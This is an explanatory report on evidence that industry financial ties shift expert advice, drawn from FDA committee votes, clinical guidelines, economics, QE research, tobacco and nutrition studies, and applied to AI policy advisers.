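Missing disclosures matter most if the undisclosed ties change what experts recommend. Medical researchers have studied whether industry ties affect advice for nearly thirty years, and they have evidence that AI policy lacks. Committees of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Members vote in public, and the agency asks about their financial interests beforehand, so researchers can compare the votes of members with industry ties to those of colleagues who heard the same evidence.

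The FDA can ignore its advisory committees' votes, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency acted in line with them in most cases between 2010 and 2021. The FDA declined to approve 67% of the drugs that a committee had voted against, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 8 in 2021, so most of the voting studies describe a period when the agency consulted its committees much more often.

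### Risk ratios, odds ratios and confidence intervals

Suppose 100 committee members with ties to a drug's maker and 100 without such ties vote on whether to approve the drug. Sixty of the members with ties vote yes, compared with 50 of those without.

The risk ratio is 60% divided by 50%, or 1.2, so members with ties were 1.2 times as likely to vote yes. Medical researchers say "risk" even when the outcome is a yes vote. The odds ratio uses odds, which are yes votes divided by no votes. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for members with ties and 50 to 50, or 1, for the others, so the odds ratio is 1.5. Both ratios describe the same gap of 10 percentage points. When they are above 1, the odds ratio is always larger, so it is a mistake to read an odds ratio of 1.5 as "50% more likely".

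A gap like this could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and for the risk ratio in this example it runs from 0.93 to 1.55. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so 200 votes are too few to rule out either that ties made no difference or that the ratio is 1.5. With 2,000 votes and the same percentages, the interval would run from 1.11 to 1.30, which excludes 1.

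Some studies instead report a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

### Fifteen years of FDA votes

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) is the largest study of FDA votes. It covers 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions, cast by 1,379 people at 379 meetings of the agency's drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter compared members who had no financial ties to any affected company with members who had ties to the sponsor (the company seeking approval), to its competitors or to both.

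| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote favouring the sponsor | p-value | Approximate 95% interval | Chance of a favourable vote, if it is 50% for members without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 54% |
| Advisory board seat, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 15 | 83% |

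The last two columns are a rough calculation from the published odds ratios and p-values. They match how Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, described the results at a conference that AJMC reported on. Kanter said that a tie to the sponsor may raise the chance of a favourable vote by about 10 percentage points, and that a seat on the sponsor's advisory board or an ownership stake raised it from 50% to 85%.

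The gap between members with and without ties depends on how popular the drug is. If 80% of members without ties favour a drug, an odds ratio of 4.97 means that about 95% of members with ties do, because support has little room to rise. The gap would be wider if members without ties were evenly split.

Owning part of the sponsor and being its paid speaker also went with higher odds of a favourable vote if the member had no such tie to a competitor, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors had lower odds of favouring the sponsor than members with no ties.

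Pham-Kanter concludes that exclusive ties go with a bias and non-exclusive ties do not. This is plausible, because an expert who advises five companies does not depend on any one of them and may have heard each company's criticisms of the others' drugs. But the evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. The odds ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 have widely overlapping intervals, so the difference could easily be chance. Pham-Kanter also tested several kinds of tie, which makes it more likely that one or two look significant by chance. The odd result for honoraria may be an example. The advisory board result is less likely to be a fluke, but its interval is so wide that the true odds ratio could be below 2 or above 10.

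In an earlier study, done for the FDA in 2009, the contractor ERG found no statistically significant link between industry ties and votes from 2001 to 2008. The Milbank Memorial Fund attributes the difference between this result and Pham-Kanter's to Pham-Kanter's much larger set of votes.

### Would the committees have decided differently?

A tilt in individual votes need not change a committee's decision. Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had often criticised the FDA, tested this in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006). They read the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. At least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings. On average, 28% of the members and voting consultants at a meeting declared one, and only 1% of members' appearances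 ended in recusal.

Lurie and colleagues took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about particular drugs and recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest. This never changed whether the result was favourable or unfavourable.

They also reported that the recount was less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and unchanged at 4. Much of this apparent tilt may be arithmetic, because the study measured the margin in votes and up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour. If three of twelve members have conflicts and all twelve vote yes, removing the three cuts the margin from 12 to 9, even though they voted like everyone else.

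Comparing votes within meetings is more informative because members with and without conflicts are voting on the same drug. Lurie and colleagues left out unanimous votes, which cannot show any difference between the two groups.

| Conflict involves | Meetings | Risk ratio for a vote favouring the drug | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| A competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
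| Either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

These results conflict with Pham-Kanter's. In Lurie's data, ties to a competitor were associated with votes for the drug, but ties to its own maker were not. Pham-Kanter found that members tied only to the maker were more likely to vote for the drug, while those with ties to competitors were not. Lurie and colleagues warned that 11 meetings were too few to say anything reliable about ties to the maker, so Pham-Kanter's finding is better evidence on those ties. Lurie's competitor result is harder to dismiss because it appeared in two different statistical tests. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any company might be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry.

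Supporters of the agency praised the study as proof that the FDA's conflict-of-interest policies were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. But Lurie and colleagues argued that nobody would accept a 10% tilt in a jury, and that committee decisions affect far more people. By 2024 Lurie had worked at the FDA and then moved to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group. Lurie's testimony to the agency that year, published by CSPI (2024), described the relationship found in the 2006 study as "small".

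Industry ties can shift individual votes without changing a committee's decision. A typical meeting had about 13 voters, and at meetings on particular drugs about 23% of them, or three people, had a conflict of interest. If each of the three were 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, that would add roughly one yes vote every three meetings, and few committees are split closely enough for one vote to matter.

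The exception came in 2005, when a committee considered whether three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors should stay on the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, against 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of members with conflicts, the committee would have recommended removing two of the three drugs. The meeting fell outside Lurie's study period and is well known because its outcome was striking, so it shows that members with conflicts can change a recommendation, but not how often they do.

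### Speakers from the public

FDA committees also hear from members of the public, who make a prepared case but do not vote. These speakers resemble witnesses at a congressional hearing more than committee members do, and the evidence on whether industry ties shift what they say is much less mixed.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. The evidence linking committee members' conflicts to their votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant association. Public speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. If half of the speakers without ties supported the drug, those ratios would mean that 75% to 86% of the speakers with ties did.

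Gentilini and colleagues found that 25% of public speakers at FDA meetings disclosed a financial conflict. An analysis reported by the trade publication PharmaVoice found disclosed conflicts in 43% of 1,481 testimonies over nine years. Both figures may be too low, because the FDA encourages speakers to disclose their ties but does not require it.

Companies seem to choose many of these speakers for their views. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting. The sponsor probably had a good idea of what the patient would say, so the money may not have changed the testimony, but it did change what the committee heard, because patients with a different experience of the drug had to pay their own way.

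People can also be tied to industry through organisations, as in the Tech Transparency Project's review of the Khanna roundtable. In Lurie's transcripts, 32 testimonies came from patient groups that acknowledged receiving money from a company whose products the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties than to its scientists' ties.

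### Guidelines, editorials and reviews

Most experts who advise policymakers on AI write reports and articles rather than vote. The closest medical equivalents are clinical guidelines on how doctors should treat a condition, and opinion pieces in journals. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, gathered 21 studies of such documents and of FDA-style committee reports, and pooled the results separately for each type of document. A risk ratio above 1 means that documents whose authors or committee members had financial conflicts were more likely to recommend the drug or device.

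| What the studies compared | Amount of evidence | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Compatible with no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines, 4 studies | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | Yes |
| Committee reports | 629 reports, 4 studies | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | Yes, only just |
| Opinion pieces | 284 pieces, 4 studies | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | Yes |
| Narrative reviews | 457 reviews, 4 studies | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | Yes |
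| All four types together | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | No |
| Individual committee members' votes | 17,816 votes, 3 studies | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 | No |

(A narrative review is an expert's summary of the research without a systematic search for all of it.)

The association is not statistically significant for any of the four document types alone, but all four ratios are in the same direction, and the confidence interval for the combined ratio excludes 1. The combined ratio deserves some caution because Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to calculate it only after planning the rest of the analysis. They estimate that someone who read seven documents by authors with conflicts instead of seven by authors without would find about one extra favourable recommendation.

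Even critics of the guideline system accept that the evidence on guidelines is limited. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* urges readers to check for conflicts, but it cites the interval of 0.93 to 1.69 and describes the influence of conflicts on recommendations as still uncertain.

The figure for committee reports may reflect something other than the members' ties. Nejstgaard and colleagues counted a report as conflicted if any member had a financial conflict. One slightly biased member among a dozen could hardly raise the chance of a favourable decision by 20% without persuading other members. It is at least as likely that the committees with conflicts were considering different drugs from those without. An old, widely studied drug, for example, may have both good evidence behind it and many experts who have worked for its maker.

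Confounding, in which another factor could explain an apparent link, affected 15 of the 21 studies that Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, depending on the type of document. They also obtained unpublished data for 11 of the studies, which makes the pooled figures more reliable than if they had used published results alone.

Asking people with and without ties the same question avoids the problem. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members* did this for a Japanese guideline on gout, where 8 panel members had conflicts and 18 did not. On one question, 7 of the 8 and 17 of the 18 favoured using a drug. On another, all 8 members with conflicts opposed drug treatment, 5 of them without qualification, while 2 of the other 18 supported it. The members with ties were, if anything, less favourable to the drugs, but 8 people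 are far too few to outweigh 17,816 votes.

Opinion pieces have the largest risk ratio, but also the widest interval because the studies of them disagreed sharply. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest the ratio could be larger because editorials leave more room for interpretation than guidelines with standard methods. If they are right, industry ties among AI policy advisers are a greater concern in articles and testimony than in long consensus reports.

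In 1995 researchers reported that calcium-channel antagonists, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs, were linked to more heart attacks, and a public dispute followed. In a well-known study, *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Stelfox and colleagues classified articles from the next year and a half as supportive, neutral or critical, and asked their authors about their finances. Times Higher Education gives the number of articles as 70.

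| Authors' position on the drugs | Had ties to a maker of the drugs | Had ties to any drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 96% | 100% |
| Neutral | 60% | 67% |
| Critical | 37% | 43% |

The gap is very large, but the percentages are easy to misread. They are the share of supporters who had ties, not the share of authors with ties who were supporters. More than a third of the critics had also taken money from a maker of the drugs.

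The same pattern appeared in a similar dispute over varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, reports that writers who played down its heart or psychiatric risks were more likely to have industry ties, with an odds ratio of about 4 for each type of risk. These cases cannot show how common the pattern is, because researchers tend to study disputes in which they already suspect that money played a part.

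Nejstgaard's review also includes one study of a conflict that is not purely financial. Guidelines with a radiologist among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening (risk ratio 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). The study covered only 12 guidelines, too few to prove much, and radiologists are paid for screening. Still, an expert with no company tie may have a career stake in a particular recommendation.

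### Research that companies pay for

Companies also fund studies that advisers rely on. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. It was published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Sponsored studies more often found that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27 [1.17 to 1.37]) and more often reached favourable overall conclusions (risk ratio 1.34 [1.19 to 1.51]).

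These intervals are narrow and well clear of 1, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Poor methods do not explain it either, because sponsored studies were as good as the others on the usual measures and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. Lundh and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias that those measures do not detect. Companies could, for example, test a drug against a weak alternative or leave disappointing results unpublished. A more innocent possibility is that companies pay for large trials mainly when earlier results look promising.

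In six papers that compared studies' results with their conclusions, the two agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). This is the finding most relevant to advice, because a legislator may read only a study's last paragraph or ask its author to sum it up. However, the interval comes close to 1, and the evidence concerns companies that paid for a particular study, which is a more direct link than a professor's general consultancy.

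### Medical leaders on company boards

The nearest medical parallel to dual affiliation is a university or hospital leader who also sits on a drug company's board. This was common at the top of American medicine and probably still is. A 2014 JAMA study examined 47 of the world's 50 largest drug companies, and ProPublica reported that 19 of them (40%) had at least one director who also held a leadership post at an academic medical centre. Among the 17 companies based in the United States, 16 did. Excluding industry executives who sat on hospital boards, these directors were paid an average of nearly $313,000 for their board service in 2012.

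A 2015 BMJ study looked more broadly at 442 health-care companies and found 279 directors with academic affiliations, including eight deans or presidents of medical schools, according to SBS's *Academics received $55 million to serve on health care company boards*. These directors typically received about $193,000 a year and held more than 50,000 shares. Together they owned nearly 60 million shares, an average of more than 200,000 each, so a few must have held far more than the rest.

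A company director has a legal duty to the company as well as an income from it. In *Ivory Tower or Gold Bazaar*, written for the American health advocacy group Community Catalyst, physician Stephen Smith concedes that academic directors might bring medicine's values into the boardroom and help universities find research partners. Smith mainly objects that nobody at the university can check whether a leader steps aside when the interests of the university and the company clash. Smith adds that colleagues and subordinates may avoid criticising the company. An AI professor who runs a large laboratory could have the same effect on junior researchers, whose views governments might also want to hear.

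None of this shows that such leaders give worse advice, because hardly anyone has studied the question. *A Framework for Assessing the Permissibility of Academic Leaders' Outside Activities* (McCoy, Gaines et al., 2025) found little empirical research on the effects of these roles and described much of the support for their benefits as "speculative and anecdotal". BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, counted only a handful of academic studies and reported that one reason is the risk of criticising people in such powerful positions. The same risk may deter research in AI, where the scientists with the closest company ties are often among the most influential in the field.

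McCoy and colleagues show how managing a close industry tie can burden an institution. The chief executive of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston was also a director of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. To deal with the conflict, the institute excluded its chief executive from every decision and discussion involving ten of its clinical trials with the company and 14 research or licensing agreements, so others had to do that work.

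They also suggest that an institution could ask whether a leader might bring the same benefits through a looser tie, such as a seat on a scientific advisory board instead of the board of directors. That makes sense for limiting the leader's legal duties to the company, but it may do less for the leader's independence as an adviser, since a seat on the sponsor's advisory board had the largest odds ratio Pham-Kanter found.

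### Do ties cause the tilt?

Companies may recruit experts who already like their products, in which case the opinion leads to the tie. This reverse causation is most plausible where the associations are largest. A company that wants advisers on a new drug will naturally choose specialists who know the drug and think it promising, and that choice could explain some or all of the odds ratio of 4.97.

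The evidence conflicts on whether ties shift experts' views or only reflect a general liking for industry. If they only reflected such a liking, experts with ties to several companies should lean at least as far as experts with ties to one. Pham-Kanter found no clear lean among experts with several ties, which counts against that explanation. Lurie's result on members with ties to competitors supports it, because those members gain nothing obvious by helping the drug under review. The finding by Stelfox and colleagues that every supportive author had a tie to some drug company also supports it.

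Lurie's and Pham-Kanter's studies compare different members with each other. A better test would check whether the same experts' votes changed after a company hired them.

How much this matters depends on the decision. An official choosing a panel mainly needs to know whether experts with ties lean towards the company, since the panel would be just as lopsided if its members had always agreed with the company as if their views had shifted. An official deciding whether to ban consultancies needs to know whether the payments change experts' views. If they don't, a ban would end the payments without changing the opinions.

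A favourable vote may still be correct. Members with ties may know the drug better, and the voting studies do not measure whether the drugs those members backed turned out to be less safe or effective.

Publication bias could exaggerate the pattern, because a study that finds a link between money and advice is easier to publish than one that finds none. Nejstgaard and colleagues looked for unpublished studies and found none, but only two of the 21 research teams could supply a plan written in advance, so it is hard to know what the others tested and left out. Several null results did appear, including ERG's study, the Japanese gout panel and much of Lurie's analysis. Nejstgaard's review also includes the work of Lurie, Pham-Kanter and Stelfox, so its pooled evidence is not independent of those studies.

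Poor records bias the comparison the other way, because counting people with hidden ties as independent makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Eleven of the 21 studies relied only on what experts had disclosed, and Lexchin cites a review in which 66% of authors' declarations did not match records of company payments. Lurie and colleagues had the same difficulty. The FDA refused their Freedom of Information Act request for the members' confidential forms, so the researchers used the statements that officials read aloud at meetings.

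The most secure estimate is the risk ratio of 1.14 for individual votes, which rests on thousands of votes and has a confidence interval that excludes 1. If 60% of members without ties favour a drug, this ratio implies that about 68% of members with ties do. Members tied only to the drug's sponsor, especially those on its advisory board, are probably even more likely to favour the drug, but nobody knows how much more likely, or how much of the difference the tie causes.

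These figures cover only experts who had passed a screening. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their wealth, invested in an affected company. It still checks members' interests before meetings, though *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, called for more openness about how the FDA decides. The voting studies therefore provide little evidence about people with the largest stakes. A congressional committee can call such a person, for example a professor who owns 3% of a start-up, without any screening.

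## Do economics, tobacco and nutrition show the same pattern?

An FDA committee votes on one drug, using trial results. Governments usually ask AI experts broader questions, such as how strictly to regulate a whole industry, and the evidence is thinner and more disputed. Economists who advise on financial rules and researchers who argue about tobacco and diet work under similar conditions.

### Financial economists after the 2008 crisis

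After the 2008 financial crisis, two groups of prominent American academics, the Squam Lake Working Group and the Financial Reform Task Force, proposed changes to financial regulation. *Dangerous interconnectedness* (Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein, 2012) examines the CVs and media appearances of 19 economists from the two groups. Fifteen of the 19 (79%) had worked for private financial firms between 2005 and 2009. Nine sat on company boards, three had co-founded firms, and eight worked for at least two firms. The true numbers are probably higher, since consultancies are hard to find unless the economist or the company mentions them.

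Of the 15 economists, 13 never mentioned a private post in the academic papers that Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein reviewed. Eleven had also written for the general media, given interviews or testified, and eight of those never mentioned a private post there. The counts include pieces unrelated to the firm's business, so some of the omissions were harmless.

Academics also testified to Congress without disclosing their private financial ties. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein cite a Reuters investigation that found this happened almost a third of the time in 96 testimonies that 82 academics gave to the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees between late 2008 and early 2010.

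It is much less clear whether the ties affected the economists' advice. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein scored each economist's proposals from 0% to 100%, with higher scores for stricter regulation and more democratic control of regulators. They say their sample is far too small to show an effect, and the scores show no sign of one. The 15 economists with ties averaged 11% for their individual proposals, and the other four averaged 12%. The highest score, 36%, went to an economist with four private roles.

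All 19 economists scored far below SAFER, a group of progressive economists that got 92%. But Epstein coordinates SAFER, and its proposals helped define the scale, so its high score was almost guaranteed. The 19 economists' low scores could reflect shared training as easily as money. They could also reflect the influence of finance on the whole profession, which would not show up in a comparison among 19 of its leading members.

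Disclosure improved after the 2010 documentary *Inside Job* criticised economists' ties to banks. By spring 2011, ten of the 19 economists had posted disclosure statements on their university web pages. When the Squam Lake group published proposals on money market funds that year, Kenneth French stayed out of the deliberations because he had a role at a firm that sponsored such a fund. The group disclosed this in the document and referred readers to its members' websites for their other ties.

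Nearly all major economics journals now have disclosure policies, but these cover papers rather than advice. Conlow (2024) argues in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking* that economics, unlike medicine and law, still has no rules that prohibit conflicts of interest or require economists to disclose them when they advise judges, legislators and regulators.

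### Central banks judging their own policy

The best-known evidence of a gap in economists' findings concerns central banks, which are public bodies. Under quantitative easing (QE), a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to lower long-term interest rates and support the economy. Central banks also employ many of the economists who study whether QE works.

*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing (QE) in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. On average, the studies estimated that QE raised economic output by 1.57% at its peak and prices by 1.42%. Estimates in papers written entirely by central bank staff were typically higher than those in papers written entirely by outsiders, by 0.72 percentage points for output and 1.28 points for prices. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect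 on output, but only half of the academic papers did.

Fabo and colleagues then followed the central bank authors' careers. They ranked job titles on a six-point scale, where moving from economist to senior economist is one step, and looked at each author's first change of rank after the paper came out. Authors who had reported larger effects on output did better. An estimate one standard deviation higher (a typical spread between studies) went with an improvement of about half a rank.

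Their survey of 24 central banks suggests how an employer could affect research without anyone asking for a particular result. Managers "always" reviewed papers before release in 38% of the banks and "often" did in another 21%. They also commonly helped choose topics.

Self-selection could also explain the gap, as Fabo and colleagues acknowledge. People who believe in government intervention may be more likely to join a central bank, while sceptics stay in universities. The German Bundesbank is a partial test, because its leaders publicly criticised QE. Its researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did, which suggests that researchers' findings reflect their employer's view and not just a general faith in central banking. But the result is statistically weak, and sceptics of QE may have preferred to work at the Bundesbank.

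The size of the gap is in dispute. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, repeated the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. The gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. In a reply under their original title, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) argued that the extreme estimates deserve full weight because they come from respected papers that central bankers cite in speeches. They also found that central bank papers reported larger effects across the whole range of estimates, though most differences were not statistically significant.

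Both sides have a stake in the subject. Weale used to help set interest rates at the Bank of England, and Weale's earlier research is among the studies with large estimates. Three of the four researchers on the other side have central bank posts, so their result is harder to dismiss as academics' prejudice.

The direction of the gap seems fairly well supported, but its size does not. Weale and Wieladek did not re-examine the findings about careers or statistical significance, and they agreed that central bank papers describe QE in more positive language.

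In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) report finding only one other study of actual bias in economics. It found that government-funded research reports larger benefits from public spending. Both studies involve public money, so the effect of company money on economists' findings is almost unmeasured.

### How much readers discount a conflict

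Barrios and colleagues measured how readers react to conflicts of interest. They surveyed about 1,500 members of the American public and two groups of academic economists, one of them from the top of the profession. Respondents read short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed them. They were then told of a randomly chosen conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust.

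| What readers learned about the paper | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company | −37% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee from such a company | −44% |
| A company supplied the data and could review the results | −52% |
| A company supplied the data but gave up the right to review | +12% |
| The author belonged to, and gave money to, a political party | −17% |

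A fee 100 times larger reduced trust in the author by only seven more points. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that readers worry less about researchers selling their conclusions than about motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe what suits them. Readers were more concerned about who controlled the data.

The economists were more lenient about conflicts in their own field. When an author had received $1 million from a company that used the trading strategy under study, trust fell by 15% among finance specialists and 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms. When the author of a paper on supermarket mergers had been an expert witness in a similar case, trust fell more among the finance specialists. Barrios and colleagues suggest that researchers admit bias more readily in others than in close colleagues. A panel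 of AI specialists that judged its own members' company ties could be lenient in the same way.

The percentages are less precise than they look because people answered in words, which the researchers converted into numbers. "Somewhat" less trust became 20%, and "seriously" less became 50%. Only 18% of the top economists and 8% of the others who received the survey replied, and those who did knew its subject. The comparisons between types of conflict are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

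Barrios and colleagues also estimated that, on average, readers think a paper with a conflict of interest should move their beliefs 39% less than an identical paper without one. The estimate does not show that such papers are 39% less accurate.

### Passive smoking and e-cigarettes

The largest gaps between experts with and without industry ties appear in research on tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews of whether other people's smoke harms non-smokers. Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that it does not. Only 10 of the other 75 reviews (13%) reached that conclusion.

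The odds ratio was 88.4 (95% interval 16.4 to 476.5) after adjusting for the reviews' quality, topic and year, and whether they were peer reviewed. None of these factors explained the difference. The interval is wide because only two industry-affiliated reviews found harm. Even so, its lower end is more than three times the odds ratio for FDA advisers who sat on the sponsor's advisory board.

This gap is so large partly because tobacco companies recruited scientists to sow doubt. In 1954 they set up a research committee whose strategy was to fund science for that purpose, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, quotes the notes of a 1988 industry meeting in London, which proposed teams of scientists around the world to "keep the controversy alive"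 about passive smoking. Company lawyers helped choose which research to fund. The companies also paid consultants to prepare expert testimony for congressional hearings.

In the 1980s the International Advertising Association published two editions of a report, edited by a marketing professor, which concluded that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) used company documents and court testimony to show that the tobacco company had written both editions. The professor presented the findings to Congress with help from the American tobacco industry's trade association in arranging it.

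The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1986 that passive smoking causes disease, so it is a poor model for an open question. Experts still disagree about whether smokers should switch to e-cigarettes or smokeless tobacco. Hendlin, Vora and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*, classified 826 journal articles on that subject from 1992 to 2016, most of which were letters, commentaries and other opinion pieces.

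| Funding or affiliation | Articles in favour of switching | Odds ratio, compared with no industry support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | – | – |
| Drug companies | 72% | 2.18 | 1.3 to 3.7 |
| E-cigarette companies | 95% | 20.9 | 5.3 to 180.7 |
| Tobacco companies | 88% | 59.4 | 10.1 upwards, with no upper limit |

(The odds ratios leave out neutral articles, which is probably why the tobacco figure is the highest although the e-cigarette share is larger.)

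Articles without industry support were split fairly evenly, so independent experts disagreed among themselves. About 65% of articles from the United Kingdom favoured switching, compared with 35% of those from the United States. These shares include industry-funded articles, but national differences in medical opinion and policy probably explain much of the gap. An expert's view on a disputed question can therefore depend heavily on factors that a declaration of financial interests would not reveal.

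### Sugary drinks and other food research

Nutrition researchers have found both strong and weak sponsorship effects. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias Regarding the Association between Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Weight Gain* (Bes-Rastrollo et al., 2013) examined 18 conclusions from 17 systematic reviews. Five of the six conclusions by authors with food-industry conflicts of interest were that there was too little evidence to link the drinks to weight gain, compared with two of the other 12 (risk ratio 5.0, confidence interval 1.3 to 19.3).

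*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) pooled eight earlier reports covering nutrition more broadly. Company-sponsored studies were more likely to reach conclusions that suited the sponsor, with a risk ratio of 1.31, but the confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.72 just includes no effect. The ratio is close to Cochrane's 1.34 for the conclusions of drug and device studies. The nutrition result is less certain mainly because there is less evidence, so it does not show that food research is free of the problem.

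The sugary drinks result is probably larger because it concerns a public dispute in which one industry had an obvious preferred answer. The same is true of passive smoking and the heart drug dispute that Stelfox and colleagues studied.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison between AI and tobacco fails most clearly on concealment. Tobacco companies publicly denied harms that their own scientists had evidence of. Bero quotes a 1986 memo in which a lawyer for Brown & Williamson advised its parent company to stop producing research abroad that would help plaintiffs. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

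A company that warns of future catastrophe may still say little about the harm its current products do. The public learned what tobacco companies knew mainly because lawsuits forced them to release millions of internal documents, and there is no comparable archive for AI companies. Still, there is no evidence as strong as the tobacco documents that AI companies have paid scientists to deny a known danger. This weakens Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison in "The Grey Hoodie Project" less than most comparisons with tobacco, because theirs concerns how companies fund universities and does not require AI to be as harmful as cigarettes.

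AI also has no agreed answer to check experts against. Barnes and Bero could treat "not harmful" as a mistake, but nobody can yet say which forecasts about advanced AI are mistaken. The dispute over e-cigarettes is a closer match for AI.

Independent advice is harder to find on AI than it was on passive smoking. Most scientists who reviewed the evidence on passive smoking had no tobacco affiliation, whereas many of the people who best understand the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them. Finance is more like AI, because leading professors kept their university chairs while they worked for banks and funds and advised on rules for the same firms.

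Independent funding is less scarce in AI than the comparison with tobacco would lead one to expect, since public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas counted. Computing power and access to unreleased models are scarcer, and companies control both. An academic who tests a company's model under a contract that lets the company review the results is in the position that reduced trust in authors the most in the survey by Barrios and colleagues. Companies can easily reduce that distrust by giving up the right to review.

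Tobacco companies all wanted the same conclusion, but AI companies do not. One may gain from costly safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford, while another gains from having no rules. It is therefore hard to predict which side an expert with a tie to an AI company will take without knowing the company's position. A study that sorted AI experts into supporters and opponents of regulation might find no difference between those with and without ties, even if every expert leaned towards their own employer's position. The Bundesbank comparison is a better model because it compared researchers' findings with what their own bank's leaders believed.

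## How could a tie change advice, and does disclosure correct for it?

Studies of medicine and economics give fairly good evidence that experts with industry ties lean towards the companies, but much less evidence of why. The reason largely determines whether disclosing a tie helps. A listener who knows about the tie can allow for an exaggerated figure, but not for a fact that a contract kept the expert from mentioning.

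### Five mechanisms

A tie can go along with different advice in at least five ways, and several can apply to the same person.

| Mechanism | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A company hires, or a committee invites, people who already agree with it | The expert held the same views before the tie began |
| Self-serving judgment | The expert sincerely comes to believe what suits the company | Views shift after the tie begins, in private as much as in public |
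| Fear of losing access or income | The expert softens criticism to keep a contract, a grant or access to a model | The expert is milder in public than in private, especially when a contract is up for renewal |
| Confidentiality | A contract forbids the expert to mention relevant facts | The terms of the contract, or facts that come out later and that the expert knew |
| Narrowed questions | A company pays for work on some questions, so experts know little about the others | Experts with ties study different topics, even if they reach the same answers on shared ones |

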